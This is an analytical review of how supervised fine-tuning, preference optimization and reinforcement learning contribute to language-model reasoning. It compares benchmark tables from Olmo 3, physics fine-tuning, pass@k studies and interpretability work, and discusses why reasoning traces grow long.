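*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives benchmark scores after each of three training stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which for the Think branch uses about 2.3 million examples, with traces largely from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. In the Think branch, the better response comes from Qwen3-32B and the worse one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The last stage is reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct mathematics, working code, following instructions and good chat responses.

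The scores for the 7B models are percentages, averaged over three runs:

| Benchmark | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition problems) | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 44.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |
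| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 | 18.0 | 28.4 | 32.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |

On AIME 2025, the Think model leads the Instruct model by 50 points after SFT but by only 32 at the end. Reinforcement learning accounts for 10 of those 18 points of narrowing, since it added 12 points to the Instruct model and 2 to the Think model. The lead also shrinks on the other mathematics tests, and slightly on puzzles and programming. Reinforcement learning therefore can't have opened the gap in this family, except on IFBench, where it helped the Think model more.

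The Instruct model's gains are probably in large part a recovery. It started from a checkpoint that scored 57.6% on AIME 2025, and SFT on direct answers lowered that to 7.2%. The score probably fell because the model stopped writing out enough of its work, since it is unlikely to lose that much mathematical ability while training on a mix that includes mathematics. DPO and reinforcement learning then restored about half of the loss. Some benefit of the long traces remained even after the SFT on direct answers. In a test on an intermediate version, Instruct models that started from the Think SFT averaged 47.8% on ten benchmarks, compared with 44.5% for those that didn't, with responses of about the same length.

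*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which fits a mathematical model to how language models choose between risky options, also found that the Olmo 3 branches differed widely after SFT. It suggests that the first SFT stage may be the main source of the difference.

At 32 billion parameters the institute also tested a longer run of reinforcement learning. It first stopped the Think model at 750 steps, then continued to 2,300:

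| Benchmark | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL, 750 steps | Think: RL, 2,300 steps | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 30.6 | 51.1 | 61.7 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |

The extra steps raised the AIME 2025 score more than the first 750 steps had, and scores were still rising when the team stopped for lack of computing power. The 7B Think model's 2-point gain may therefore reflect the length of the run as much as the method.

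DPO makes it harder to divide the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning. On ten benchmarks, the 7B Think model averaged 70.1% after SFT. Adding only reinforcement learning raised the average to 71.9%, adding only DPO raised it to 72.7%, and adding both raised it to 74.1%. These are single evaluation runs, so differences of a point mean little, but DPO raised the average at least as much as reinforcement learning here and used a fraction of the compute.

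Continuing SFT on the Qwen3-32B responses lowered the model's average from 70.3% to 64.5%, but using the same responses as the preferred half of DPO pairs instead raised it to 72.9%. By that point the model had little left to gain from copying those answers, but it could still learn from the contrast with bad ones.

### One physics model, trained both ways

Olmo's training stages come in a fixed order, so each later stage starts from the model the earlier ones produced. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead trained the same model separately by reinforcement learning and by SFT. For each problem in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework behind particle physics, the model must derive a result and write it as a short Python function, which a program then runs against test values.

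Both arms of the experiment started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and used the same set of "Easy" synthetic problems. This model had already learned to write long traces by imitating R1, so the experiment measures what further training adds to a reasoning model. In the reinforcement-learning arm, the model made 32 attempts at each problem and earned a reward of 1 for each attempt whose code passed every test. In the SFT arm, it imitated correct solutions by Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger reasoning model.

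| Test set | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy synthetic problems (80) | 39.4% | 54.1% | 58.4% |
| Medium synthetic problems | 26.7% | 43.2% | 45.4% |
| Hard synthetic problems | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Problems from textbooks and lecture notes | 8.8% | 14.4% | 10.1% |
| Problems from research papers | 19.1% | 25.0% | 19.5% |
| TPBench (theoretical physics) | 25.7% | 31.4% | 29.0% |

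The paper reports larger effects in its error analysis. On the 20 problems each method improved most, wrong attempts fell by 65% with reinforcement learning (from 1,378 to 480) and by 67% with SFT (from 1,499 to 493).

Picking the most improved problems guarantees a large improvement, because it leaves out every problem on which training did little or made things worse. It also favours problems on which the model happened to be unlucky before training or lucky after it. With 100 attempts per problem, luck plays a small part, so most of the inflation comes from leaving out the other problems. Across all 80 problems, the share of wrong attempts fell from 60.6% to 45.9% with reinforcement learning (a 24% reduction) and to 41.6% with SFT (a 31% reduction). The averages imply that on the 60 problems outside each method's top 20, wrong attempts fell by only about 8% with reinforcement learning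 and 15% with SFT.

SFT's lead on the Easy problems depends on the teacher. Woodward and colleagues tried three teachers and a mixture of all three, and reported the best of these four options, which makes SFT look somewhat better. The other three reached 47.3% to 50.4%, below reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had a similar advantage, because they chose its checkpoint by validation score.

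Reinforcement learning's lead over SFT is harder to explain away on the problems written by people. On problems from research papers, SFT gained 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error, while reinforcement learning gained 5.9. A plausible reason reinforcement learning transfers better is that it strengthens solutions the model can already produce, whereas SFT pulls the model towards another model's way of handling one kind of problem. Reinforcement learning took 640 GPU-hours, compared with 5 for the SFT run and 144 for generating the traces for all the SFT experiments.

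### Which errors fall during reinforcement learning

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reinforcement learning mainly improves planning. They identified four causes of failure by reviewing failed attempts by hand. GPT-4o then assigned one cause to each failure, and the researchers merged the causes into two groups. "Planning & Strategy" covers flawed logic and bad plans, and "Others" covers mistakes in calculation and in recalling facts. Planning errors fell more than other errors in every model they plotted. In Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the other errors did not fall at all.

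Three things weaken this result. The description of the labelling gives no rate of agreement between GPT-4o and human readers. The planning group also includes flawed logic, such as an invalid inference in the middle of a sound plan, so it is broader than its name. Finally, GPT-4o assigns only one cause to each failure. If an attempt contains both a bad plan and an arithmetic slip, GPT-4o may label it a planning failure. If training then fixes the plan but not the slip, the failure moves to "Others". Arithmetic could therefore improve without "Others" shrinking, which may have happened in Qwen2.5-7B-Base.

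Wang and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't rely on GPT-4o. They collected phrases of three to five words that recur across many solutions, such as "let's try a different approach", and classified the tokens in these phrases as planning and all other tokens as execution. Early in training, models quickly became more confident about execution tokens. Later, the variety of planning phrases grew along with accuracy and solution length. This is a correlation, and longer solutions would contain more varied phrases anyway.

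The paper's training experiment is a better test. It uses a variant of GRPO that raises the advantage of planning tokens from A to A + 0.2·|A|, which reinforces them more in successful answers and penalizes them less in failed ones. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 65.1% with this variant and 60.0% with ordinary GRPO. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the variant made almost no difference (0.8% against 0.5%). Training that targets planning seems useful, at least for models that are already good at mathematics.

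The physics experiment gives a different answer. Woodward and colleagues had gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, strip abandoned approaches from each wrong attempt and compare the rest with a reference solution. Ten problems were in the top 20 of both methods, which allows a direct comparison over 1,000 attempts per model:

| | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
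| Wrong attempts | 721 | 240 | 214 |
| Major factual errors per wrong attempt | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Major mathematical errors per wrong attempt | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Mathematical errors became more frequent per wrong attempt, but their total fell from about 360 before training to 154 after reinforcement learning and 128 after SFT. Factual errors fell further, from about 400 to fewer than 70 with either method. The number of logical errors per wrong attempt, measured on each method's own top 20, stayed about the same.

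Errors of recall fell most in the physics study, while Wang and colleagues put them in the group that fell least. The subject may explain part of this difference, since quantum field theory requires many more facts than competition mathematics. The studies also label errors differently. The physics scheme has no category for planning, and its "factual" errors include misreading the problem and contradicting an earlier result. With a longer list of labels, the judge switched between them from run to run, and experts often considered both choices valid, so Woodward and colleagues cut the list to four. They checked the judge against other models and got comparable results, but they give no error rate for the labels.

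These problems affect the similarity between the two right-hand columns less, because the same judge labelled both. SFT and reinforcement learning removed largely the same errors, so a drop in one type of error isn't a sign that reinforcement learning caused it.

### Repeated runs and standard settings

Many smaller teams have reported large gains from reinforcement learning on small models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, April 2025) tested how well such claims hold up. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Scores on small benchmarks varied by 5 to 15 points between runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choice of tokens. Changing the hardware moved one model's AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points.

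The researchers then retested published models with the same software, suitable settings for each model and ten runs per AIME test. Most models made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B lost most of their advantage over it. The starting model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, while the three Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15%, scored between 28.9% and 31.3%. Hochlehnert and colleagues accept only DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0%, as a robust improvement.

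That verdict is a little too harsh. The paper classes FastCuRL as a modest gain that didn't carry over well to AIME 2025, but FastCuRL is within about 3 points of DeepScaleR on all six benchmarks and ahead on three. The paper also compares gains with the spread of single runs, although the average of ten runs is about three times as precise as one run. Given that precision, FastCuRL's lead of 7.6 points on AIME 2024 is unlikely to be due to the choice of random seed.

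Reinforcement learning produced clear gains when it started from base models. Open Reasoner Zero raised Qwen2.5-7B from 64.6% to 83.9% on MATH-500, compared with 77.1% for Alibaba's own chat version. Most of the other models trained this way scored below or close to the official chat versions.

SFT on reasoning traces looked stronger. OpenThinker2 reached 41.0% on AIME 2025, where its starting point, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 7.3%. The researchers conclude that SFT generalizes better, but the two methods started from different kinds of models. The SFT models began as chat models without training on long reasoning traces, while most of the disappointing reinforcement-learning models began as distilled reasoning models that had already benefited from it. DeepSeek's 7B distilled model scored 39.0% on the same test, about the same as OpenThinker2.

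Later results support part of the criticism. The physics experiment used 100 attempts per problem, and reinforcement learning still improved a distilled model on every test set, so the method can help after distillation. But Woodward and colleagues also tried it on Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and couldn't improve on the model's original performance. They suspect that the model was too small and already too heavily optimized.

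Memorized test answers don't explain the gains from reinforcement learning in the Olmo 3 family. If training only brought out answers that the model saw during pretraining, random rewards could raise scores too. Ettinger and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 base model with random rewards, and its scores stayed flat or fell, whereas real rewards raised them.

### What to credit to each stage

Put side by side, the AIME 2025 results from these studies depend heavily on whether the model had already learned to write long traces.

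| Model before reinforcement learning | Long traces already? | Before | After | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B base (Open Reasoner Zero) | No | 0.0% | 15.7% | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | No | 18.1% | 58.8% | Wang and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | No | 20.4% | 32.5% | Ettinger and colleagues |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (DeepScaleR) | Yes | 22.3% | 30.3% | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
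| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (Light-R1) | Yes | 39.0% | 41.0% | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Yes | 62.7% | 64.6% | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 32B Think, 2,300 steps | Yes | 70.7% | 78.1% | Ettinger and colleagues |

The training runs differ in length, data and algorithm, so the exact figures aren't comparable, but the gains range from 12 to 41 points without long traces and from 2 to 8 with them. The two methods seem to be partly substitutes. Either can get a model to write out and check its work, and whichever is applied first produces most of the gain. The Qwen3-4B result fits this especially well, because that model could already reason at length with thinking on. Reinforcement learning may have carried that behaviour over to its non-thinking mode, as Adhinarta and colleagues found with distillation.

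In a released pair such as Olmo 3, most of the gap in mathematics and programming therefore comes from SFT on long traces. Reinforcement learning adds a smaller improvement, which grows with longer training, and accounts for much of the progress in following precise instructions. In the physics experiment, it also improved transfer to unfamiliar problems.

SFT can only teach what its examples contain, though. It taught Olmo 3 to correct itself, but it cut the physics model's explicit self-corrections from an average of 24.2 to 14.4 per trace, while reinforcement learning left the average almost unchanged. Some of the traces in Olmo 3's SFT data came from R1, which learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning. Part of what a student model gains from SFT therefore comes from reinforcement learning on its teacher.

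The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the reasoning data used in pretraining. R1-Zero learned to reason at length without any SFT, but its base model had been trained on a great deal of human reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to two early Olmo 3 base models trained on different amounts of reasoning data late in pretraining. For the model trained on less, responses never grew longer, and it didn't learn to backtrack or verify its answers.

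## Does reinforcement learning add new abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model has written, so it may teach no new reasoning and only get the model to use its best reasoning more often. To test this, researchers let a model try the same problem many times.

### Counting successes over many attempts

The ordinary accuracy score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. The more general pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k independent attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so for that problem:

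pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts will solve it at least once in 64 attempts about 96% of the time, because the probability that all 64 fail is 0.95^64, or about 4%. For a benchmark, researchers average this success probability over all problems. To estimate it for k attempts, they usually collect a larger number of attempts, n, on each problem, count the correct ones, and compute the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include a correct one. This estimate is less noisy than one from a single batch of k.

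If training raises the success rate on that problem from 5% to 60%, pass@1 rises twelvefold, but pass@256 barely changes because it was already close to 100%. If the success rate had started at zero, both scores would have risen. So when pass@1 improves and pass@k at large k does not, the training has probably made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

The test can't prove that an ability is absent, though, because a model that solves a problem 1.2% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

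### The case that the base model could already do it

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning makes existing abilities more reliable comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, with versions of the same models further trained by reinforcement learning alone. Each model attempted the problems in six mathematics benchmarks, with up to 16,384 tokens per attempt and up to 1,024 attempts per problem on the hardest benchmarks.

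The trained models solved more problems than the base models with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model's solve rate at k = 128 was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained counterpart's.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested it on 821 others:

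| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end of training, the model solved about 43 fewer of the new problems within 256 attempts than the base model did. Most of that loss came after step 150, when pass@1 was barely improving on the new problems but still climbing fast on the training problems. This looks partly like overfitting to a small training set. The loss also varies by algorithm. In a comparison of six algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, and three matched or slightly beat the base model's 69.1%.

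Of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the base model's 23. Yue and colleagues then checked, on only two problems, how likely the base model was to write the trained model's responses. They measured this with perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the tokens of a text. The trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so the base model could plausibly have written them.

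Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to imitate R1's traces, scored well above its base model at every k. Training on a stronger model's traces can add solutions that the base model would not find by itself.

### How training can lose rare solutions

The reward does not penalize correct answers, so a model's losing the ability to solve some problems during training needs an explanation. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* locates this loss in what it calls boundary problems, which the model sometimes solves over repeated attempts but usually does not.

 

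That July 2026 paper supports the idea with a simplified model in which a problem has one common wrong approach and one rare right one. Training can settle on the wrong approach before the right one appears among the sampled answers.

This is easy to believe. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains no correct answer 85% of the time. All the advantages are then zero, so that group does nothing to reinforce the rare solution. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the same weights, and presumably pushes the model towards whatever approach works most often on those problems.

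### Right answers by luck

A correct final answer on the 200th attempt may also be a lucky guess. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, give the example of a probability test in OMEGA, a collection of generated mathematics problems, that has only 30 different answers. The untrained model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts, but random guessing among the 30 answers would have a 99.98% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 256 attempts.

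Lucky guesses are less likely on AIME, because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Blind guessing would still have a 23% chance of finding the right answer within 256 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024. Models don't guess blindly, and their wrong answers tend to cluster, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often they would guess correctly.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection, and two of their findings show that guessing can't explain the whole result. When they removed the AIME 2024 problems that the base model occasionally got right without writing any reasoning, 18 of the 30 remained and the curves looked much the same. They also found the same pattern in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests and guessing almost never works.

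Dragoi and colleagues propose a stricter measure, Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They show that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds τ, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1). For k = 256, the average threshold under these weights is 0.4%, so pass@256 mostly reflects whether the model can solve a problem about once in 256 attempts.

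They applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on unfamiliar variants of five OMEGA tasks:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pass@1 | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| Problems solved in at least 20% of attempts | 14.9% | 22.7% |
| Problems solved in at least 80% of attempts | 1.1% | 12.0% |

This is consistent with the finding that reinforcement learning improves reliability. The disagreement is over whether a solution that appears once in several hundred attempts should count as an ability, and it hardly should for somebody who needs one answer.

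### Right answers by bad reasoning

A correct answer can rest on faulty steps even when it isn't a guess. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore count an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought". On this measure, the trained model DAPO-Qwen-32B stayed ahead of its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. It showed no such improvement on Minerva.

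A language model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. To pass, a trace had to be complete as well as accurate. Base models often skip steps, so some of the gap may be due to the trained model writing out its work more fully.

Wen and colleagues also prove a result about why rewarding answers should favour sound reasoning. Let α be the chance that a sound trace reaches the right answer and β the chance that an unsound one does. If α is greater than β, and the groups are large, sound traces get a positive advantage on average and unsound ones a negative advantage:

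average advantage of a sound trace = (1 − p_c)(α − β) / σ

Here p_c is the share of traces that are sound, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose 20% of traces are sound, and sound traces reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10%. The average advantage is then about +1.46 for sound traces and −0.36 for unsound ones.

The theorem explains how training can reduce reasoning errors without checking any steps. It doesn't show that training creates new reasoning, because training can reinforce sound traces only if the model already produces some, meaning p_c is above zero.

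Human checks suggest that base models write sound reasoning for most of the hard problems they solve. Yue and colleagues read the correct attempts at problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model.

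Their standard may have been generous, however. One of the two base-model solutions they print as correct contains two errors that cancel. The model has to add 195, 367, 562 and 900, which makes 2,024, but it writes 1,924. It then has to subtract 437 + 2 × 234, which is 905, but it subtracts 805. Both figures are too low by 100, so it still gets the right answer, 73. The method is sound, and the model had already rejected two earlier attempts after reaching impossible results, so it was not guessing blindly. But searching 2,048 attempts for right answers also raises the chance of finding solutions whose errors happen to cancel.

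### A curriculum with some help from a teacher

The most direct reply is to train a model that solves more problems at large k. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report doing this with five models, each trained in three rounds. In each round, the researchers first sample up to 256 attempts at every training problem to find the model's limit. They then pick 20 to 43 problems near or just beyond that limit, have a teacher model write solutions, and fine-tune the model on those solutions. Finally, they run ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. The teacher's solutions are meant to raise the success rate on some problems above zero, so that reinforcement learning has correct attempts to reward.

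Curriculum training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases, a starting model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem. The curriculum-trained model solved 226 of these, but it also failed all attempts at 38 problems that the starting model had solved, so 350 cases remained unsolved.

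The effect of ordinary reinforcement learning varied widely around its average. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@256 on MATH-500 by 18.2 points and raised Qwen3-8B's on AIME 2025 by 24.4. The larger gains are hard to interpret because some starting scores are so low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the reasoning-tuned model that Wen and colleagues trusted as a judge, solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 on its first attempt in these tests. Something must have kept it from giving usable answers, perhaps a tight limit on output length. Training that fixed such a problem would raise pass@256 without adding reasoning ability.

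The teacher also matters. Cai and colleagues show that a model can get past its old limit with a few dozen of a teacher's worked solutions followed by reinforcement learning. They don't show that reinforcement learning alone is enough, and their result fits the earlier finding that distillation extends what a model can solve.

### Borrowing one token in 25

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) added parts of the trained model's behaviour to a base model to see how much of the improvement each part produced.

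Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and no SFT, then gave the base and trained models 120 problems from AIME 2022–2025, with 16 attempts at each and a cap of 8,192 tokens. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%. If it only made the base model's preferred responses more likely, power sampling, which does the same without training, should bring a similar gain. Power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain on MATH-500 across three pairs of models, but on AIME it did no better overall than always picking the base model's most probable next token. It also left more AIME responses without a final answer (22.4%, up from 12.2%), so the method may simply handle long solutions badly.

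The main experiment combines the two models while they write:

1. Both models read the problem and everything written so far.
2. Each model's most probable next token is compared with the other's.
3. If the two differ, the software adds the trained model's token. If they agree, it samples a token from the base model in the usual way.
4. Both models continue from the extended text.

When the trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, pass@1 reached 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered between 86% and 107% of the gain for the three pairs, one of which used a Llama model.

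Four percent comes to about 250 tokens per response, and each one affects everything the base model writes afterwards. The responses also grew to nearly the length of the trained model's. The method also checks the trained model at every position, and uses the base model's own output only where the two agree on the most likely token. The experiment shows that the useful changes are concentrated in few places, but not that they are small.

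#### The first word and the later ones

Every combined response began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Zhang and colleagues therefore forced the base model to start with that word and let it write the rest on its own. Its pass@1 rose to 13.23%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain.

That figure is uncertain, because the base model's score ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% across runs, and forcing it to begin with "Alright, I" raised the score to only 11.61%. Some of the benefit may also have little to do with reasoning. In 43% of the cases where the base model would have begun differently, its most likely first token was "Assistant", which means it was continuing the prompt's formatting instead of starting a solution.

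The later tokens contributed more, adding another 5.2 points after the same opening. To test whether the gain came from the trained model's choices or just from less random sampling, Zhang and colleagues used the base model's most probable token where the two models disagreed, and this reached only 14.74%.

In a sample of successful responses, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and about 2% were openings and pause words such as "Wait". Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut pass@1 to 4.48%, although the trained model writes the word almost six times per response. The trained model seems to have learned when pausing to check is useful, which helps explain why the value of self-correction differed so much between the two variants of Qwen3-4B that Nyandwi and colleagues compared.

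The base model's uncertainty is a good guide to where training changed its predictions most. The base model lacks a good choice of token at those points.

#### Results over 256 attempts

| Model, 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
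| Qwen3-4B combined | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-8B combined | 27.2% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 72.5% |

In this separate, larger run, the base models again caught up by k = 256. But the combined 4B system solved 6.1 percentage points more problems than the trained model (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). It also solved 5.9 points more than the base model, though that interval just includes zero. Picking one of the two models at random for each whole response, with odds set to match the combined system's pass@1, solved only 61.45% of the problems.

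The trained model's choices are therefore more useful than its own pass@256 suggests. Its attempts are less varied, with 3.2 different openings in 16 responses compared with 15.6 for the base model, and this probably keeps it from solving some problems. The combined system draws on the base model's variety and the trained model's better decisions. Zhang and colleagues avoid claiming that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could never write, which 256 attempts couldn't establish.

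The method is meant for studying models and would be impractical in a product, because both models have to run for every token. The 256-attempt experiment on the 4B pair took about 1,012 GPU-hours. The tests of openings and inserted words also cover only one small model on competition mathematics.

### Formatting first, reasoning later

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for changes in the model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into a large set of features, many of which respond to something recognizable, such as a line break or an arithmetic sign. They trained one autoencoder on activity from the starting model and all its later checkpoints so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct over 600 steps of GRPO.

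Only about ten features changed much, mostly near the network's output. The ones that grew stronger respond to paragraph breaks, the start of a new step, formula delimiters and arithmetic operators. Features for the people, objects and units in a problem grew weaker.

The scores show why formatting matters so much. The reward required a correct answer inside a specified wrapper, so the researchers measured accuracy with and without that requirement:

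| Model | Correct and in the wrapper | Correct in any format | Wrapper used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After 600 steps | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before training, with the strengthened features added artificially | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

The rewarded score more than tripled, while accuracy with answers accepted in any format rose by 3.3 points, well within the margin of error. Adding the strengthened features to the starting model reproduced the effect without any training. On a benchmark that accepts only one answer format, this would have looked like a large gain in mathematics.

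Longer training had a larger effect. After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, the model scored 40.8% when correct answers in any format were counted, up from 30.0% for the starting model in that comparison. These scores are consistent with a test of 120 problems, so the improvement would be about 13 more correct answers. Du and colleagues call it a modest but real gain in reasoning.

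They also asked whether the base model could already solve the problems that the trained model newly got right. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they found 29 GSM8K problems that the trained model got right and the base model got wrong when it always picked the most probable token. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. It succeeded in 23.5% of single attempts and solved 91% of the problems within 16 attempts, so they weren't especially hard for it. The result shows where one small model's gains on easy mathematics came from, but it is little evidence about harder material.

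Worked examples in the prompt seem to help the base model almost as much as reinforcement learning does on easy problems, but much less on harder ones. On GSM8K, a few examples raised the base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that reinforcement learning achieved without them. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised the score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning reached 61.4%.

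### Consequences for reasoning errors

This evidence is consistent with the claim that reinforcement learning reduces reasoning errors in ordinary use, where a user normally sees one response. If a model reasons soundly in 60% of its attempts instead of 5%, the user sees far fewer errors, even if the model could already reason soundly some of the time. But the evidence counts against calling this reduction a new skill, at least for models of this size after training runs of this length. For anyone who can generate hundreds of attempts and check the answers automatically, the base model may be just as good or slightly better.

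Formatting is a bigger problem for the claim. Some of the improvement over a base model comes from giving a proper answer in the expected place, which a chat variant has usually already learned to do. Gains measured against a base model therefore tend to overstate a reasoning-tuned variant's advantage over its chat counterpart.

These studies mostly compare a trained model with its base. Some, such as the tests on OMEGA and on programming, compare a chat model with the same model after extra reinforcement learning, but the result is not a released reasoning-tuned variant. Released variants have often learned from long written traces as well, and distillation is the only method here that clearly raised the number of problems a model could solve at large k. A Thinking model may therefore have abilities that its Instruct partner lacks, even if reinforcement learning supplied none of them. Yue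 and colleagues come closest to testing this by plotting Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct alongside R1's distilled 7B model, which has the same base, but they discuss only the distilled model's lead over that base.

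## Why do reasoning-tuned models write so much, and why do some never finish?

Reinforcement learning made R1-Zero's responses about eight times as long as those of its base model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave both models 500 problems from the MATH dataset and measured the average length of their responses in characters:

| Response | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero | Growth |
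| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |
| Not in the required format | 881 | 7,870 | 8.9 times |

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the same training, so at least some of the extra text was probably useful. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy and response length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the output cap to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps, so the old cap must have been cutting off some attempts.

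### Extra text as extra computation

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes, so it can do little work in a direct answer. A long trace allows more computation and keeps intermediate results where the model can use them again. Responses get longer as reinforcement learning strengthens habits that use these extra tokens, such as checking.

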